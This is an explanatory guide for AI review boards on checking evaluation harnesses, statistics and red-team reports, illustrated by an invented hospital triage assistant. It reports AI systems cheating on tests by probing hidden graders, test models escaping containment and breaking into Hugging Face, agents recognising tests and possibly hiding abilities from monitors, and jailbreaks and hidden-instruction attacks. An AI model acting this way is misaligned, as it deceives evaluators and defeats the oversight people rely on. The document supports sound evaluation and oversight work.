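# How AI review boards can get the expertise to judge evaluations and red-team reports

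## What AI review boards decide and what they are given to read

An AI review board has the authority to approve, attach conditions to, defer or refuse the deployment of an AI system, or to give formal advice on that decision. Some boards sit inside the companies that build AI systems, others inside the organisations that buy and use them, and a few inside governments. The procedure is much the same in each. A team or company that wants to deploy a system (the applicant) assembles a file of evidence (the dossier), and the board reads it, asks questions and decides. The board can err by approving a deployment it should have stopped (a wrong approval) or by stopping one it should have approved (a wrong refusal).

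Most of the dossier is technical material, including test results and accounts of deliberate attempts to break the system. Many of the people who vote on it have never run either kind of test.

### Who sits on the boards and what they can stop

A developer's safety committee reviews the company's models before release. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board and named four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

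In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The Foundation's announcement names only him and Kolter as members, while Inside Philanthropy also lists D'Angelo. If all four original members are still serving, the committee now has five members, two of whom, Kolter and Christiano, specialize in machine learning research. D'Angelo once ran technology at Facebook, and the other two made their careers in military intelligence and law. So even at a leading developer, some members presumably have to take part of the evidence on trust.

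Accounts of the committee's power differ slightly. Fortune (2025) described a panel that can halt a release it finds unsafe. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said that members can request delays until the company meets certain conditions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee require safety measures, including a halt. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, as *Not For Private Gain* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions need the committee's consent.

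The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or more data before the final review had held a model back many other times. A board can evidently slow a release without a vote, by asking good questions. But someone has to know what to ask, and Not For Private Gain, written by critics of OpenAI, found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. They may still have some, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what support the committee gets.

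Not every refusal comes from the committee. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably within the scope its users had authorised. The company's head of safety systems explained the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but did not say whether the committee had any part in it. Staff have usually made several judgements before a dossier reaches the directors, who will never see them as separate decisions.

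A deployment committee sits within a company, hospital or public agency that wants to use a system somebody else built. Its members tend to come from operations, information security, privacy, law and risk, and in a hospital also from medicine and nursing. They generally do the committee's work alongside another job. The committee can refuse a product, confine it to one department, insist that a person confirm every output, or demand a trial first. It cannot alter the underlying model or stop the vendor selling it to other organisations, and unless the contract provides for it, the committee may have no right to see how the vendor ran its tests.

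Government testing bodies have the reverse problem, expertise without authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, employs people who evaluate advanced models, including for abilities that bear on national security. Christiano worked there and keeps an advisory post, in which he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. But federal testing of models before release is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for this testing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the scheme as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that developers gave the Biden White House in 2023. Under such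 a scheme, testers can discover a danger and warn the developer, but they cannot order it to stop.

### One application: a hospital triage assistant

Suppose a hospital's digital services team wants to install an assistant in the emergency department. (The hospital and all its figures are invented.) A nurse enters the patient's complaint, age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. The assistant proposes one of five urgency levels and gives its reasons in two sentences, and the nurse accepts or changes the proposal. A vendor sells the product, which runs on a large language model from a big developer. The hospital team is the applicant, but the vendor wrote most of the evidence.

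The committee has seven members: the medical director, an emergency physician, a senior nurse, the head of information security, a privacy lawyer, a finance manager and a patient representative. Ten days before the meeting they receive a dossier of 140 pages, which contains:

- a description of the intended use, including the patients for whom nurses should not use the assistant, such as infants;
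- evaluation results: the vendor ran the assistant on the records of 2,000 past visits, and its proposal matched the level chosen by a panel of senior nurses in 92% of them;
- a red-team report, in which testers made 400 attempts to mislead or misuse the assistant and succeeded in 12;
- the safeguards: the nurse's confirmation, a fixed rule that sends any patient with very low oxygen straight to a doctor, and a log of every proposal;
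- the developer's own papers on the underlying model, which cover general abilities and hazards but not triage;
- a plan for monitoring the assistant after launch, with the name of the person who can switch it off;
- a two-page argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An evaluation harness produced the 92% figure. A harness is the software, together with its settings, that gives a model its tasks, tools and budget, records what it does and scores it. This one gave the model each past visit as text, took one answer and compared it with the nurses' level. If its settings count a proposal one level away from the nurses' choice as a match, 92% means something much weaker than exact agreement, and the figure alone doesn't show which scoring rule was used.

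A red-team report describes how people or programs deliberately tried to make a system fail or cause harm, and what they found. The vendor's testers typed misleading notes, hid instructions in a referral letter and tried to extract another patient's details. Such reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met a stated definition of success. Twelve successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 3%. That rate depends on what the testers tried and what they agreed to count as a success, and it would offer little reassurance if all 12 successes came from the same easy trick.

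Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, budget or further training. It matters most when the ability is dangerous. A tester who asks a model once for help with an intrusion, gets a refusal and records "unable" has learned little about what a persistent attacker could get from it. A vendor applying to the board also has strong reason to seek the best possible triage score for its product, but much less reason to spend weeks eliciting its worst behaviour.

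At the meeting, the emergency physician asks how many of the 2,000 visits belonged to the most urgent level. The team answers that there were 50, and that the assistant placed 6 of them too low. The 92% figure was correct, but the assistant missed 12% of the patients for whom a miss is most likely to be fatal. The committee can approve the assistant, approve it with conditions, defer the decision or refuse. It defers live use and allows an eight-week silent trial, in which the assistant makes proposals that the nurses do not see. It also asks for separate results on the most urgent patients.

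That is a respectable outcome, and it came from clinical knowledge. But nobody on the committee thought to ask whether the vendor had adjusted the assistant's prompts on the same 2,000 visits it later used to score the assistant. If it had, the score is weaker evidence of how the assistant will do with new patients. Anyone who had built evaluations professionally would probably have asked about this early on.

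### The applicant knows more than the board

Review boards in general share the hospital's difficulty. The applicant wants a particular answer, and it chooses which tests to run, which results to put in the summary and when to stop looking for faults. Even an honest applicant will know things about its system that it leaves out of its submission. At AI developers the problem starts earlier because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the company that creates a model can also be the main assessor of its safety. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) proposes judging every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

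Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how much a review board's dossier can leave out. In July, models that the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, an OpenAI team had noticed in May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but had not understood what this meant. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. If nobody did, no amount of expertise on the committee would have helped, because it had nothing to question.

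When the evidence does reach directors, they often doubt their ability to use it. Deloitte (2025), in *Governance of AI*, surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives worldwide, and 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in its previous survey. In the 2025 survey, 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. The US National Association of Corporate Directors found in its 2025 survey of public company boards that about 62% set aside time for AI at full board meetings, while 27% had written AI oversight into a committee's charter.

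These figures are self-reported and cover company boards in general, most of which never vote on a particular AI deployment. The American figures also measure attention to AI, which is easier to acquire than understanding. Still, if two thirds of respondents report little or no knowledge of AI, the share who could find a flaw in a vendor's evaluation harness must be far smaller than the remaining third. Boards could respond by adding an expert member or by getting expert help, which is a separate decision.

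### The White House accord

Since September 2026 the largest American developers have had a common outline for supplying boards with evidence from someone other than the applicant. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which comes to this:

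1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats get particular attention, as does the risk that a model hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that the company fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outside party makes its own assessment of whether the same controls work.
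4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, oversees the whole arrangement, and ensures that the company repairs what they find.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that it creates no legal duty, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. They did not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, whether anyone outside the company will read the results or what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. These gaps matter a good deal because the company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

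Auditing controls is also different from judging a release. An auditor under the accord reports on whether the company's safeguards operate as the company intends. Such an audit might have caught a gap that OpenAI has acknowledged, which is that the monitors it uses to check its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But even if every control works as designed, the company may have overlooked a hazard when designing them, so a committee still needs the dossier to judge whether a particular model is safe to deploy. Some developers have gone beyond the accord and promised to admit embedded reviewers, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

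After administration officials met with the companies on December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees are to aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, and the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by the same date. An auditor hired at the deadline would have one month before that meeting. The committee might therefore receive little more than a description of the controls, and its members would need to recognise that describing the controls is not the same as testing them.

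## How to check an evaluation harness and its results

To check a score, a reviewer examines each part of the harness that produced it: the task set, the prompt and tools, the budget, the number of runs, the grader that marks the answers, and the rule for combining the marks. Somebody then usually compares the total with a threshold. A fault in any part of the harness can change the score a lot, even when the model stays the same.

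The reviewer needs five kinds of file: the tasks with their reference answers, the configuration file that holds the settings, the grader's code or instructions, the transcripts, and a results table with one row for each attempt. A transcript is the full log of what the model read, wrote and did during an attempt. An applicant that ran its test with ordinary care should have all five, so if it won't supply them, it should give a reason, such as patient confidentiality or dangerous content.

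### The task set

The tasks have to resemble the work the system will do. Researchers call this construct validity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University ranked it above the other marks of a good evaluation at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). In the example of the invented hospital, the vendor tested its triage assistant on the records of 2,000 past visits. If those records include notes that a doctor added an hour later, the model had information that no nurse has at the front desk. A triage nurse who reads twenty of the task files will probably notice this, but a machine learning specialist may not. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the same workshop that organisations often leave such domain experts out when they define their measures, and that this leads to misleading evaluations.

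The tasks may also have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair problems from public code repositories that developers long used to report progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Another OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement did not.

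A reviewer asks when the tasks became public, when the model's training data ends, and whether the applicant adjusted its prompt on the same tasks it later scored. The prompt's dated version history answers the last question, which nobody on the hospital's committee thought to raise. Fresh tasks are better protection than any of these answers. NIST, the US standards institute, started a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A hospital can do much the same on a small scale by withholding the records of 300 recent visits from the vendor.

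### Prompts, tools and memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two genuine scores on it because, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the foundation ran the model on two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the 62.7%, which Astra reached at maximum reasoning effort, with the 96.7% it scored in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none".

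OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers could not understand why a model that had completed a Pokémon game did so badly on simple puzzles, so they read its attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same finding.

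The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the second to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A deployment committee should care most about the harness that resembles the product it is buying. A safety committee looking for dangerous abilities should take the higher score seriously, because an attacker can use the better setup. An attacker can also give a model better access to tools, which consistently improved performance on the British government's cyber evaluations, according to the trade association techUK's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

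Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. An applicant can make the same mistake in a dossier, with a table that compares its product, run with every feature on, with a rival's published score. The configuration file should list the full prompt, the tools, the model version and how the harness handles long conversations. If the applicant cannot supply these details for both products, the reviewer should disregard the comparison.

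### Budgets and repeated runs

A harness also limits how long a model may work, usually in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has reported that raising such limits changes measured capability, the difficulty of tasks agents can solve, and the apparent speed of progress. In its own cyber tests, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Even with this limit, two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks. Without it, success rates would have been too high for AISI's method to give a reliable estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

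The results table should record why each attempt ended. If many of the failed attempts ran out of budget, the score reflects the budget as much as the model's ability. A reviewer can ask for a graph of success rate against budget. If the success rate is still rising at the budget limit, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a board worried about misuse should treat it as one.

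Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a board can learn little from a single run. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally capable models could differ by at least that much in about one such comparison in four. The runs do show that both models can complete the attack. For a dangerous ability, that matters more than the ranking, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

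The hospital's nurse, by contrast, gets one proposal per patient, so the committee needs the average rate, not the best of ten runs. The reviewer should ask how many runs the applicant planned, how many it carried out and what it did with the rest. The reviewer should also ask about any gaps in the numbering of the results table.

### The grader

A grader may be a person, code or another model. Each makes mistakes, which can raise or lower a score.

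SWE-bench Verified uses test code to grade solutions. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix failed if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

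The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. That is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A flawless programmer with no advance knowledge of the tests would therefore have scored around 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so many of their remaining failures may have been grading errors.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was a test that checked too little, which can inflate a model's score by letting an incomplete repair pass. AI agents that reviewed the same tasks put that share at 4.1%, so a reviewer who relies on automated checks alone may miss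 many of the lenient tests.

The grader must also decide what to do about cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains the measure: it is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and not the time the model itself can keep running. The model cheated more often than any public model the testers had tried on that harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers scored those attempts:

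| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

There is a case for each of the three rules. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding the loophole is itself a skill. Discarding the attempts left the testers without data for several of their most informative long tasks, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the suite. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

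A less candid applicant than METR could have reported any one of those rows alone. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found some cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The evidence of cheating is in the transcripts. A reviewer should ask how the applicant looked for it, how many attempts were flagged, and what the score is under each scoring rule. To test the grader, the reviewer can give it answers known to be right or wrong, then have two people mark fifty transcripts without seeing the grader's marks. If the grader is a model, the applicant should report how often it agrees with human markers.

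### From many marks to one number

Combining the marks involves choices, such as how much weight to give each task. An unweighted average treats every task as equally important, which is how the hospital's 92% hid the misses among its most urgent patients. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told the National Academies workshop that evaluators should break results down by context and by the groups of people affected.

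A reviewer can recompute the total from the results table in a spreadsheet, which takes perhaps an hour and requires no knowledge of machine learning. If the applicant labelled the rows by group, the reviewer can also compute a separate score for each group. The reviewer should also count the rows. If the dossier mentions 2,000 visits and the table contains 1,870, somebody removed 130, and the committee needs to know which ones and whether that happened before or after the applicant saw the scores.

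### Comparing the number with a threshold

Many dossiers end by comparing the result with a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies and noted that each policy it originally studied used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone develop a biological weapon. Companies typically describe these thresholds in words, but the test produces a number, so someone has to justify the score chosen as the cut-off. The reviewer should look for that justification and check that it was written before the score was known, because an applicant that chose its cut-off after seeing the score has not really tested anything.

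The comparison also has to allow for uncertainty. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a board had set a hypothetical limit of four hours, the point estimate would be under it but the upper end of the range would be over it. A board should decide in advance which of the two to use. For a severe hazard, the upper end is the better choice because it is more cautious.

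Sometimes an evaluation's conclusion depends little on its headline test. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it had declared its own measurement unreliable. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That reasoning may well be sound, but a board that accepts the conclusion should know that it is partly trusting the developer's own numbers.

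### How far chance can move a score

A test uses a sample of the tasks a system might face. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 10 points. A rival product that scored 65% on a test of the same size may therefore be no better. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so an applicant needs four times as many tasks to halve it.

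At the hospital, the assistant's overall score of 92% on 2,000 visits has a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. The assistant missed 6 of 50 urgent patients, a rate of 12%, but the margin on that rate is about 9 points, so the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 21%. The miss rate for urgent patients matters more than the overall score and is much less certain, so the committee had good reason to ask for more urgent cases.

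The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but many are not. Test writers often produce several variants of one problem, or ask five questions about one document. If the 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five variants, and a model that solves one variant always solves the other four, the test contains only 20 independent results, and the margin grows from 10 points to about 21. In less extreme cases, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r*, normally between 0 and 1, measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of five and an *r* of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin is about 17 points.

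Repeated runs on the same task are related in the same way. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks give a much better idea of how the model does on those tasks, but the sample is still 100 tasks. A reviewer should ask how many groups the tasks fall into and whether the applicant's interval accounts for that grouping. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical method that accounts for this layered structure.

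The simple standard error formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model fails all 100 dangerous tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of independent attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate. Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is a lot if thousands of people will use the system.

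### When "no significant difference" proves little

In 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and a hurried reader could conclude that the models gave no help.

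The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, about 3.8 points here. So the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better. With so few successes this method is crude, and more exact ones give a slightly wider range. A gain of 6 points would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI lowering a novice's chances, having no effect, or almost doubling them.

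"Not significant" means that chance could plausibly explain the observed difference. To show that a model is safe in this respect, an applicant has to name in advance the largest tolerable effect and then show that the whole interval lies below it. This trial would not have met that standard if a board had set the limit at 3 points. It is still far more informative than a quiz, because it was randomised and used real laboratory work, and it ruled out very large effects on completion for the people and models in it. Those models date from the middle of 2025, so a board judging a newer one can't assume that the result carries over.

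Boards will see the same reasoning in more ordinary claims, such as a vendor's statement that its assistant showed "no significant difference" in errors between older and younger patients. If the test included only 40 older patients, it would have been very unlikely to detect a difference even if one existed.

### Results that look safer than they are

A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the testers did not try very hard to elicit the skill. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous skill, GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% might have reassured a board, even though a harness setting caused the low score. A board cannot easily spot poor elicitation from a dossier, because a weak test and a weak model produce the same low number.

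The reviewer can ask how many days the testers spent improving prompts and tools, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. The results table should distinguish "refused" from "tried and failed". For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, the model's raw written reasoning, and what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. An applicant that tested only the public version has measured the model's ability and its safeguards together, so the results don't show what the model could do for an attacker who gets round the safeguards.

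Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or conceal what they can do. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about the test environment. In an experiment by AISI, an AI agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures. An agent that can do this can probably also tell a test from a real assignment.

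Reviewers can search the transcripts for passages in which the model speculates about being tested, and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour elsewhere. A search that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it seems. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. It therefore approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. A board can ask any developer whether it follows the same policy.

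### Current guidance on running and reporting tests

Several bodies have set out what a good evaluation report should contain, though none of their documents binds applicants. The easiest for most boards to use is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, initially for chemical and biological tests. It comes with a short template. Developers state what threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human baseline performed, and how the results affected their decision. A hospital does not need the parts about weapons, but it could send a vendor the other headings almost unchanged.

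In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft covers, in order, choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is more useful to people who run tests than to committee members who review them, but reviewers can take questions from it.

AISI followed on October 12, 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the problems facing advanced AI developers and the technical practices AISI considers most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models, so it is mainly relevant to developers' safety committees. The institute's earlier publications are more specific about particular parts of a harness.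 They include a protocol for elicitation experiments and a framework for checking model-based graders.

Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that these include confirming containment before agents resume work. The document does not cover how to report scores, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, a safety committee has reason to ask whether any incident interrupted the tests in its dossier and whether the total still includes results from the affected runs.

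### What a reviewer can learn from the dossier, the logs and a rerun

A competent reader can use the dossier alone to work out the margins of error, check whether the tasks fit the intended use, spot comparisons between results from different harnesses, and list what is missing. In the hospital's case, this would have taken an afternoon and turned up the small number of urgent patients and the unexplained scoring rule. But the reader has to assume that the applicant reported its results truthfully and that the grader worked.

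A reviewer who has the logs can recalculate the total from the results table and check the transcripts for cheating, refusals, marking errors and attempts that ran out of budget. Reading transcripts is slow, so reviewers normally take a random sample and add the attempts that look odd, such as very fast successes. AISI has released open-source tools for this work, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Reviewers cannot tell from the logs what a better prompt or a larger budget would have achieved, and they cannot be certain that the applicant handed over all of the logs.

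Only a rerun can answer those questions, but it can be partial. If the hospital runs the assistant on 100 fresh visits, chance could move the score about 5 points either side of the vendor's 92%. A score of 80% would mean that something is wrong with the vendor's figure or that the hospital's patients differ from the vendor's. The reviewer can then change one setting at a time to see how much each affects the result. AISI has published an engineering playbook, with links to code, for organisations that want to build their own testing platform, but a deployment committee will more often pay somebody who already has one.

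Even a full rerun may not expose a model that hides its behaviour. METR considers it impossible to confirm through ordinary testing before release that a model hasn't simply become better at evading its monitors. METR thinks confirming this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which no dossier provides.

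## How to check a red-team report

An evaluation normally uses a fixed set of tasks, but red-teamers decide as they go what to try next, and they stop when they run out of time, money or ideas. A board therefore needs to know how thoroughly the testers searched before it can interpret what they found or failed to find.

### What the report should contain

| A usable report gives | If it is missing, the board should doubt |
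|---|---|
| The harms the testers looked for | whether anyone tested for the harm that worries the board most |
| Who attacked, and with what skills | whether a more capable attacker would also have failed |
| The hours they spent | whether "no findings" reflects a strong system or a short test |
| The access they had | whether an insider, or an outsider who knew more, would do better |
| The exact version and safeguards tested | whether the results apply to the system now up for approval |
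| The definition of success | whether the attack success rate can be compared with any other |
| Every attempt, including the failures | whether the applicant picked which attempts to count |
| The severity of each success | whether the successes were embarrassments or disasters |
| Whether somebody retested the fixes | whether the fixes work, and what else they broke |

Published reports often omit details that a reviewer needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes how four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The card explains the testers' access well, including the special interface that showed them where in the safeguards an attempt had failed. It also defines success fairly well, since a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI checked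 how much the jailbreak impaired the model's abilities. None of the organisations found a qualifying jailbreak. But the card omits how many hours they spent and how many attempts they made, so a reader can't tell how much weight to give that result.

The number of hours a red team spent matters because safeguards now take longer to break but can still be broken. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* covers two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that had only an hour could have broken the older model and reported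 the newer one as secure.

AISI itself gives a more complete account of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to test hacking ability. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other run short. AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured the test, which let the models start with more access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits, including that no human security team was defending the network. A board reading this knows what happened in every run and can judge how much the error matters.

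A reviewer should also check what the applicant counted as one attempt. In an earlier AISI cyber test, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is 8% of runs. Counting each action as a separate attempt would give 16%. Neither percentage describes any particular model, because 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

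### What the numbers allow a board to conclude

An appendix to the invented hospital's dossier breaks down the vendor's 12 successes in 400 attempts. Misleading notes worked in 3 of 300 attempts, and instructions hidden in referral letters worked in 9 of 40. All 60 attempts to obtain another patient's details failed.

The 60 failures do not prove that the attack is impossible. The rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

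(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 60 attempts the bound is 3/60, or 5%. An assistant that gave away a patient's details in one attempt out of twenty, on average, would still give away nothing in 60 attempts about 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the vendor would need 300 attempts without a success.

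The misleading notes succeeded in 1% of attempts, but the risk also depends on how many attempts there will be. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% in 300. A board therefore needs an estimate of how often people will try, and the applicant should supply one.

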